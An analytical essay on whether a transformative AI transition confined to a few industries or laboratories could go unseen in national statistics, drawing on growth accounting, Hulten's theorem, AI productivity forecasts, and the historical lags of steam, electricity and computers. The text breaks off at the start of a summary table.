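# Detecting a transformative AI transition that most people do not experience

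## What the search is for and why the transition could go unseen

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Those revolutions eventually changed how nearly everyone lived, but they began in particular places and trades, and an AI transition could begin the same way. For a time, its effects might stay within a few industries, or the few companies that hold most of the world's computing power, while everyone else commutes, works and shops much as before. A concentrated transition is a transformative change that is already underway but has so far affected only a few industries or organisations.

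Governments, investors and safety researchers have reason to ask whether a transformative AI transition is underway in late 2026. Neither everyday observation nor the opinions of people who build AI can settle the question, and most people's surroundings would look the same either way. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected statements from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk that the world is already in "the singularity", the point at which machines speed up their own improvement. The article also warned that even a rapid explosion of capability inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life.

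### What counts as transformative

The usual definition comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

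- AI systems are able to do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that people later credit with driving such a transition.
- AI systems are able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

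The wage test measures only ability, so a system that could do half the world's paid work would pass as soon as its developers finished it, before any employer had bought it. The science test depends partly on ability and partly on hindsight, because nobody can know which technology will get the credit until long afterwards. Karnofsky also allowed that the impact might come from a fairly small number of domains. Still, Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that by "transformative AI" it means something far larger than what people usually call a "transformative technology" or a fourth industrial revolution.

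*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) starts from economic history instead. It calls a change transformative if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has. Such changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and extremity (how large they are). Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI without a qualifier changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI does too, and the change is large enough to alter the long-run trend in measures of human progress, which only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

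The two schemes differ on breadth. Karnofsky's wording requires AI to set off a great transition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve their top level for changes that are both broad and extreme, although they too classify a technology by its potential, so it can qualify before its effects arrive. They say in a footnote that breadth and extremity usually go together and that, for practical reasons, they concentrate on cases with both. A concentrated transition is extreme without being broad, at least for a while, so neither scheme settles how to classify it.

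### The economic yardsticks

Economists looking for a transition would normally begin with a few national figures. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital (machines, buildings, software) do not explain, and economists calculate it as a remainder:

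growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

Suppose output grows by 4%, hours by 1% and the stock of capital by 6%, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital then accounts for 2 points of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 for total factor productivity. Labour productivity has risen by about 3%, more than half of it because each worker has more equipment. This matters for AI because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses them productively.

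A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Economists think such technologies eventually raise productivity across many industries, so national growth figures are a sensible place to look for one. But those figures would be a poor way to detect something like the atomic bomb, which transformed relations between the great powers without being a general-purpose technology.

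### Capability, use and outcome

Much confusion about AI's impact comes from conflating capability, use and outcome. Capability is what a system can do when somebody tests it. Use is what people and organisations actually have it do. Outcome is what changes as a result, such as output, prices, jobs, discoveries and who holds power.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of capability, and its results over time show how quickly capability can change. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a human professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned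 job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. It earned only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991), so the projects it completed were mostly cheap ones.

Thirteen months later the best published score was 41.3%, by Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of that rise may not come from better models. When an earlier version, Fable 5, scored 16.1% in July, the evaluators had given the agents a second AI that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repair, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, against $50 for its rivals. A client with a $200 job has little reason to give it to an agent that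 may spend $150 and fails about five times out of six. At 41.3% the client has more reason to use the agent, but someone still has to check the result, and a client who cannot tell good work from bad gains less than the score suggests.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and others that were hard to evaluate, including back-end software development. The results also depend on the standard used. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on regular tasks at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and research planning, and the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met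 the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026 in a working paper summarised in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Profiles, education and past ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the posted hourly rate became a better one. The data stop before Fable 5's July score, so this market had begun to shift while agents could still finish very few projects alone. Presumably many clients needed only a chatbot's help with part of a job. By contrast, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

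AI capability therefore predicts outcomes poorly, in both directions. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists reasons an occupation can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks: customers may want a person, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices may create enough new demand to keep workers busy. AI use is also an unreliable guide. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear.

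### Four ways to miss it

First, the change may happen in only a few industries. A small industry can change completely and barely affect national totals, particularly if its product is knowledge that other industries have not yet used.

The transition could also happen inside only a few organisations. AI developers use their own systems, including some they have not released, to write code and run experiments. If that made AI research several times faster, the evidence would be in company records, and the public would see only the resulting products.

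Delay is the reason with the most historical precedent, since factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Faulty measurement can also miss effects that have already arrived. When a business buys an AI service and uses it up making its own product, the service is an intermediate input, which GDP does not count separately. If the service also improves quickly, statisticians need a good deflator (the price index that turns spending into a quantity of output) to detect that the same money now buys more.

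These possibilities can be true at the same time, and some are easier to check than others. An industry's output is usually public, but a laboratory's internal research speed usually is not. Delay is the possibility most likely to mislead, because a technology whose effects are delayed looks the same so far as one whose effects will never arrive.

In a later essay, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compares the situation to water heated from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The water isn't bubbling, but a thermometer shows that it is getting closer to boiling. The COVID-19 pandemic was similar in January 2020, when hospitals were quiet and only the growth in reported infections was alarming. The comparison supports watching underlying causes as well as visible effects. It is less useful for predicting timing, because water boils at 212 degrees, but nobody knows the equivalent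 threshold for AI or has a way to measure progress toward it that other experts would accept, as Karnofsky concedes.

### How observers explain the quiet

The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion in 2026, argues that machines smarter than people are "certainly here" but that the world "remains much the same". Most people use AI daily and there is a huge data centre boom, yet employment shows no great disruption and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. Smith considers two explanations, that institutions are slow and that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, but thinks the gains could still be very large because data centres and robots can multiply the number of minds at work, even if no single one is much cleverer than a person. Smith calls that "basically another industrial revolution". These observations are evidence against a broad transition in 2026, but much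 weaker evidence against a concentrated one, which would not change commutes or national employment charts.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it rapidly improve itself. The lack of earlier change would make this path dangerous, because extremely capable systems would arrive in a society much like today's. Forethought compares it with a "turbocharged economy", in which many sectors speed up first, and "epistemics first", in which AI changes how people find information and make decisions. It does not find the case for concentrating on the silent path very compelling. Large jumps in technology are rare, systems well short of the final breakthrough should already be able to change a good deal, and adoption can be quick once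 quality passes a certain level. Most people already use AI, so a completely silent explosion looks unlikely. A milder version, in which AI research speeds up much more than anything else, remains possible.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still need years of clinical trials unless somebody reforms the trials. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research by itself, because expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading AI agents. "Transformative" has a more modest meaning in this line of work than in Karnofsky's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already counted electricity and the internet as both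 transformative and "normal".

Many people in AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence to follow quickly, and the world to change radically very soon after that (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). If they are right, a concentrated transition would be short, and an observer who waited for national statistics would have little time left to act on them.

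### Can a change that few people feel be transformative?

One might object that this uses the word "transition" too loosely. The industrial revolution is called a revolution because it changed how people lived. If a few laboratories now do research much faster, that may be a promising start, but calling it a transition presents a forecast as an observation. Worse, the claim that a transition is hidden looks impossible to disprove, because any year without visible change is consistent with it.

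The objection has a point about the word "transformative". By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, a change confined to one domain is at most narrowly transformative, however extreme it is. But the practical question is whether a process that will produce the broad effects is already under way, and people can usefully ask that before the effects arrive, as some did about infections in January 2020. Power can also shift before daily life changes. A government that gained a decisive military advantage from AI would have altered the world before its citizens noticed any difference in their jobs.

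A claim that a transition is concentrated in one industry or laboratory must be open to disproof, so the absence of visible change in most people's lives can never count as evidence for it. Anyone who makes the claim has to show that the pace of change inside that industry or laboratory has broken clearly with the past. They also have to show how that change leads to consequences on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance because faster AI research yields systems that can do most other work. The claim fails if the insiders' own records show an ordinary pace of change, or if they show an extraordinary one that has no route to such consequences.

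### Three hypotheses

That leaves three descriptions of the present to choose between.

| Hypothesis | What is happening now | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary technology boom | AI is useful and attracts heavy investment, but its effects stay within the range of earlier technologies such as electricity or computers | Fast growth in leading industries and laboratories, at rates that past booms also reached |
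| Concentrated transition | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution has begun in a few industries or organisations | A clear break with past rates inside them, a route to the rest of the world, and national figures near normal |
| Broad transition | A change on that scale has already reached most of the economy | Growth in output and productivity far outside its usual range, across many industries |

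The label "ordinary" can include important technologies, since electricity would fall in the top row. The hypotheses concern only the present, so a boom in 2026 could still turn into a transition in 2030. National statistics are most useful for detecting a broad transition. They may look nearly identical under a boom and under a concentrated transition. To tell those two apart, an observer has to look inside the industries and companies where the change would have started.

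## Working out how much a narrow boom can move national totals

An industry's effect on growth depends mainly on how much people and businesses spend on its products, so small industries barely move national totals. Simple arithmetic, which many forecasts of AI's economic effects also rely on, shows how large an improvement in a small industry could go unnoticed.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when an industry becomes slightly more productive, national total factor productivity rises in proportion to the industry's sales:

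national productivity growth = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × industry's productivity growth

An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is its own productivity growth multiplied by its Domar weight, which is the ratio of its sales to GDP. For example, an industry whose sales equal 4% of GDP and whose productivity rises by 10% adds 0.4% to national productivity. If several industries improve, their contributions add up. The weights of all industries sum to more than 1 because sales include those to other businesses.

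Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy and is an approximation that works only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production, which each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. The theorem implies that a large setback to either would do the same damage, but people can shop elsewhere far more easily than they can do without power. As electricity became scarce, its price would rise sharply, its share of spending would grow, and each further loss would reduce output more than the one before. Something like this happened with crude oil in the 1970s. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the oil shocks reduced world output by 0.23% if the change in oil's share of spending is ignored, and by 0.61% if it is included.

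Gains, by contrast, have a diminishing effect. As electricity gets cheaper, its share of spending falls, so each further improvement adds less to the national total. This makes the benefits of AI harder to detect in national totals. The exception is competition within an industry, where one firm's product can replace another's. If AI makes one company much better than its rivals and it takes their customers, its share of sales grows, and it can add more to the total than its original size would suggest.

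### A 1% industry that doubles its output

In a hypothetical economy, people spend 100 in total, including 1 on an industry that sells only to final customers and buys nothing from other businesses. Over one year, AI doubles the industry's output and halves its price, and nothing else changes.

The simple rule multiplies the industry's 1% share by its 100% growth, which gives 1 point of GDP growth. That values the extra output at last year's price. At this year's price, last year's output would have been worth 99.5 and this year's is worth 100, so growth is only about 0.5%. US statisticians use a chained Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the two answers:

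√(1.010 × 1.005) ≈ 1.0075

The doubling adds about 0.75 percentage points to measured growth if it happens in one year. Statistical agencies chain this figure, meaning they repeat the calculation each period with new prices and link the results. If the doubling took five years, the chained total would be closer to 0.7%, or 0.14 points a year, which is too little to notice in a GDP release.

The industry's share of spending, meanwhile, has not changed, because customers buy twice as much at half the price and so still spend 1 out of every 100 dollars on it. An analyst who tracked the industry's share of GDP in current dollars would find no sign of the boom, and if the deflator did not capture the fall in price, the boom would not appear in the real figures either.

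An industry that kept doubling its output and halving its price every year would add about 0.75 percentage points to annual growth. In an economy that normally grows by 2% a year, the increase would eventually be noticeable. But this assumes that customers keep spending the same amount on the product even as its price falls.

### Elasticity of substitution and the Baumol effect

The elasticity of substitution measures how much buyers change what they use when relative prices change. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another and buyers then use 0.5% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so spending shares stay constant. In this case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, Hulten's rule applied to logarithms is exact for changes of any size. At an elasticity of 0, production needs its inputs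 in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become.

The difference is small for small improvements but becomes enormous as they grow. Suppose tasks that make up 5% of an economy's costs become 1,000 times more productive, and the workers and machines this frees move to the other tasks.

- With fixed proportions, the economy saves nearly all of that 5% and no more. Output rises to about 1 ÷ 0.95, a gain of 5%.
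- With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by about 10%.
- With constant spending shares, output rises to 1,000 raised to the power 0.05, a gain of 41%.

In the fixed-proportions case, a twentyfold improvement would deliver almost all of the gain, and a further fiftyfold improvement would add only about a quarter of a percentage point. This is why very large improvements in a narrow set of tasks can have little effect on GDP.

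When the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts from sectors that improve quickly to sectors that don't. The slow sectors eventually make up most of the total and reduce its growth. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced the cumulative growth of US total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

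Computers are the obvious precedent for AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The 1% industry's share of spending would also fall if its elasticity were 0.5. After ten annual doublings of productivity, its output would be about 32 times higher instead of 1,024 times, its share would be down to about 0.03%, and the decade of progress would have added about 2% to GDP.

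### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries. He calculated the ten-year gain in total factor productivity by multiplying four numbers: the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that businesses will find it profitable to hand to AI, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value those tasks add. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula on an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper and got an answer ten times larger. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (2026) sets out the inputs side by side.

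| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all go in the same direction and the inputs are multiplied together. The 20% comes from research that rated the exposure of individual tasks, and the 60% from research that rated the abilities each job requires. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that this figure assumes AI will get no cheaper for ten years. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the same study implies about 50%. For cost savings, Acemoglu averaged two experiments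 on workers using AI and left out a third, on programmers, because he considered it too narrowly defined, while Aghion and Bunel included it.

Aghion and Bunel clearly have the better argument on profitability. It is harder to judge who is right about the other inputs, and their own estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Both forecasts rely on experiments published in 2023, which used far weaker tools than those of late 2026. Both also count only savings on existing work, so neither includes new inventions. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) builds up an estimate from 65 US industries and finds a gain of up to 0.9 points a year, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services.

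*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, takes a similar approach but attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the tasks that people perform, does 40% of the work within those tasks, and cuts the cost of that work by about 36% (0.45 in logarithms). With labour earning 60% of income, Hulten's first-order formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2% more total factor productivity by 2030. The paper's full model, with an elasticity of 0.5, gives 2.9%. Hulten's formula is therefore good enough for a change of this size, and the choice of inputs matters much more than the choice of formula.

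By 2030, the extreme scenario raises total factor productivity by 13.4%. It raises GDP by more, 32%, because businesses also invest more, and GDP is by then growing by 15% a year. But the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a reading taken in 2026 could not distinguish them.

### Weak links

The case for expecting slow growth even from very capable AI comes largely from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, so the least productive tasks limit output. They calculate that if AI made everything software now does infinitely productive, US GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3, because software is only about 2% of GDP. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by just under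 a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

These figures are low because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work stop working. If they and their equipment could move freely to the remaining tasks, the gain from automating a third of the economy would be close to 80%. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes time, so the lower figure may be a fair guide to the first few years but not to the long run.

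Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. They run the simulation under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, machines never do the last few, and an intermediate case. One path ends in explosive growth and another in near-stagnation, but for 75 years nobody could tell them apart from the growth figures. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes that essay as strong reason to expect modest effects over that period.

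The same research contains the best argument against assuming that bottlenecks will keep holding growth down. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the existing machines kept improving, 87% of the subsequent growth in US total factor productivity would have disappeared. By this estimate, growth came mostly from automating more tasks. The 87% is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and halving its estimates nearly eliminates the gap they find between the progress of machines and of people. If AI automates more tasks quickly, the bottlenecks will disappear quickly too. With 95% of tasks infinitely productive, their formula gives 3.6 times the original output, or about 72 times if everyone moves to the remaining 5%. With no human tasks left, nothing in the model limits growth.

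The speed of automation is therefore decisive. When Jones and Tonetti assume the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), supports this. It found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

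The elasticity is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti infer their value of 0.3 from studies of how businesses substitute machines for labour, most of which find values below 1. Korinek and colleagues note that some estimates of the elasticity between tasks exceed 1, and at such values weak links would hardly limit output.

### Would a large transition be visible anyway?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the common view that AI will change the world mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D).

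Their first premise is that R&D contributes less to growth than people assume. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private R&D accounted for around 0.2 percentage points of that and, on their reading of the literature, public R&D for a similar amount, so together they made up roughly a fifth of the growth. Capital investment accounted for about half. The economy also spends about 20 times more on labour overall than on R&D labour, so most of the money to be made from AI is in ordinary work.

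They also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks that an official US database lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The rest need manual work, equipment or long coordination with other people. In their view, by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and businesses will already have used it to replace workers on a large scale. They therefore expect the takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", meaning spread across the economy and obvious to most people.

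If Erdil and Barnett are right, the quiet of 2026 is evidence that no large transition has begun. But their argument is about the complete automation of research, and a laboratory could speed up its work considerably by automating only the coding and analysis. They reply that the laboratory would soon run short of computing power for experiments, which is plausible, but they concede that nobody has a good estimate of how soon. Their claim about where the economic value lies also does not show where AI will first change the balance of power.

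Low economic value can make a research boom harder to detect, so an acceleration of science could be well advanced before it visibly affected GDP. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, faster research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take decades to pay off. They think this is probably a lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback from research to further automation.

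### What flat totals rule out

Hulten's rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate the size of boom that would have caused a given change in national growth. The table assumes that spending shares stay constant. If the elasticity is below 1, an industry's share shrinks as it improves, so it would need to improve faster and faster to keep making the same contribution.

| Industry's sales relative to GDP | Extra productivity growth needed to add 0.5 points a year | Extra productivity growth needed to add 2 points a year |
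| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 65% a year | 640% a year |
| 5% | 11% a year | 49% a year |
| 20% | 2.5% a year | 11% a year |

Several years of normal growth in well-measured totals would therefore be strong evidence against a broad transition. If a fifth of the economy were improving by an extra 11% a year, national growth would roughly double, and only an equally large slump elsewhere could hide the rise. Normal growth also counts against the version of Jones and Tonetti's model in which the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Statistical tests like those of the economist William Nordhaus address how many years of data an observer needs and how large a rise would stand out from the usual fluctuations.

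For an industry that makes up 1% of GDP, the same figures rule out very little. It could become 50% more productive every year, a rate almost no industry has ever sustained, and add only 0.4 percentage points to growth. Flat totals also can't rule out the early stage of a much larger change. Korinek and colleagues observe that AI's muted effect on the labour market so far fits both a modest scenario and the very beginning of an extreme one.

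An industry's sales are an even worse guide to the harm it could do. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its dangers, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. Someone who used a superhuman programming system to attack the financial system could cause enormous losses in a year when AI had added almost nothing to GDP.

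## Setting the waiting time from steam, electricity and computers

A narrow boom can leave national totals almost flat, but the arithmetic doesn't show how long that can last if the technology will eventually change the whole economy. Economists usually estimate the wait from steam power in Britain, electric power in American factories, and computers. These took very roughly 80, 40 and 20 years to have a large effect on productivity, although each figure depends on the starting date.

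### Cotton and steam in Britain

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795, according to figures in Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Cotton output grew by around 7% a year between 1770 and 1815.

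Growth in output per worker across Britain did not clearly rise until about 1830, some 60 years after Richard Arkwright patented a spinning machine in 1769. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reports that output per worker grew by 0.43% a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.31% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92% from 1830 to 1860.

Historians now date the surge in British growth much later than they once did. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831, but Crafts later put the figure at 29% (Wrigley 2003, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*). Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Those estimates were too high partly because older indices gave too much weight to cotton. Someone who judges today's economy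 mainly by its technology companies would make the same mistake.

Cotton was too small an industry to drive growth across the whole British economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers. Much of the benefit also went abroad, because Britain exported so much cloth that its own progress drove down the price. By the late 1820s, a standard piece of printing cloth cost about a fifth of what it had in the early 1780s, relative to other goods. Harley (2019) argues in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* that British incomes rose much less than they would have if export prices had not fallen.

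Steam took even longer. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 Britain had only 160,000 horsepower of steam, about the same as its water power. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates what steam added to growth by multiplying the growth in horsepower per worker by the engines' share of national income, then adding the savings from cheaper power. From 1850 to 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and the engines' share of income was about 1.2%, which gives 0.06 percentage points of annual productivity growth. Cheaper power added another 0.06 points and railways added 0.26.

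| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Crafts's later figures for the last two periods are slightly higher, at 0.41 and 0.31, but the timing is the same.

The main cause of the delay was cost. Early engines burned so much coal that water power remained competitive for many uses, and a year of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines eventually used about 60% less coal than Watt's, but they needed better boilers, and engineers put much more effort into developing these engines once physicists had explained why high pressure helped.

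Railways supplied about two-thirds of steam's peak contribution, but the first major line did not open until 1830, 60 years into the steam era. Nearly all of the railways' contribution up to 1850 (0.14 points out of 0.16) came from the extra capital the country was building, and very little came from more efficient transport. Data centres could also contribute first through construction and only later through efficiency.

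### What people noticed at the time

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when textile machines were already spreading. *Significance of Smith's 'Unawareness'?* (Kennedy, 2005) finds little or no evidence that Smith was aware of anything like an industrial revolution. Smith thought that every country would eventually acquire its "full complement of riches" and stop growing, and that Holland was close to that point. David Ricardo still argued in 1817 that the limited supply of land would hold down both wages and profits permanently.

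In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley dates the full recognition of sustained growth to the generation of Karl Marx. Coal would have been a useful clue, since England and Wales burned 12 times as much in the 1850s as in the 1750s. But coal use per head had been rising at a fairly steady rate since the 1560s, so no decade would have stood out as the start of something new.

Ricardo did notice the decline of hand weaving. Cheap yarn at first created a lot of work for people who wove it by hand at home. Their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. As power looms spread, the wage fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 hand weavers remained by 1850. Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but within two years he changed his mind and added a chapter about it to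 his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress, which Ricardo saw as a member of Parliament, probably contributed to his change of mind.

The weavers' experience revealed the change decades before national output did, but for the first 25 years it was misleading. Anyone who surveyed them in 1800 would have concluded that machines create well-paid work.

### Engels' pause

Wages may take longer still to respond. Allen (2009) calculates in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. In Allen's model, new technology increased the demand for capital, so profits rose first. Owners reinvested those profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital to match the technology.

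Crafts disputes much of this. Newer data lower the estimated rise in output per worker to about 38%, and he argues that Allen used the wrong price index to calculate labour's share of national income. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, but prices fell fastest for manufactured exports such as cotton cloth. Adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, wages roughly kept pace with output per worker in the long run. On this calculation, labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%.

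Crafts probably has the better case on labour's share, because Allen's figure for the middle of the century is well below the other estimates. But living standards improved slowly on either account. Even in the data Crafts uses, what workers could buy with their earnings rose by only 14% between 1770 and 1830. Slow wage growth is therefore poor evidence of whether something important is happening.

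### Electric factories

Power stations began selling electricity in the 1880s, but electricity did not overtake steam in American manufacturing until around 1920, and the switch was not complete until the 1940s, according to Rinehart (2026), *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. Steam-powered factories used a large central engine to drive all the machines through shafts and belts, often over several floors. A manufacturer who only replaced the engine with an electric motor kept the old layout and most of its disadvantages. The large gains came from single-storey factories, where manufacturers could arrange machines to suit the work.

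Manufacturers had to pay for such factories and also learn how to run them. The economic historian Paul David called the process "a long-delayed and far from automatic business"; his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* made this case famous. The process gathered momentum in the United States only after 1914–17, and the main boost to productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) cites an estimate that electricity eventually raised productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points a year.

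### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Personal computers had been spreading through offices since the late 1970s, but US productivity growth stayed low until 1995–2005, when it rose from 1.4% to 2.7% a year.

But computers did show up in the statistics by then. In figures that Crafts takes from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, US output per hour grew by 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990, and information technology contributed half of that, 0.68 points. Growth from everything else was so weak that the total looked disappointing. From 1996 to 2001, information technology contributed 1.79 points out of 2.43. Its share of business income had roughly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.3%, so further improvements in it added more to overall growth.

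Crafts suggests in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. This view may trust the statistics a little too much, because growth accounting assumes that businesses earn a normal return on their equipment and so would credit a useless computer with much the same contribution as a useful one. Still, one technology can make a large contribution while total productivity growth stays flat, so an observer in 2026 should estimate AI's contribution separately instead of waiting for the total to rise.

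### From three cases to a range

| Case | Start of the count | Large effect on productivity | Wait | Main cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
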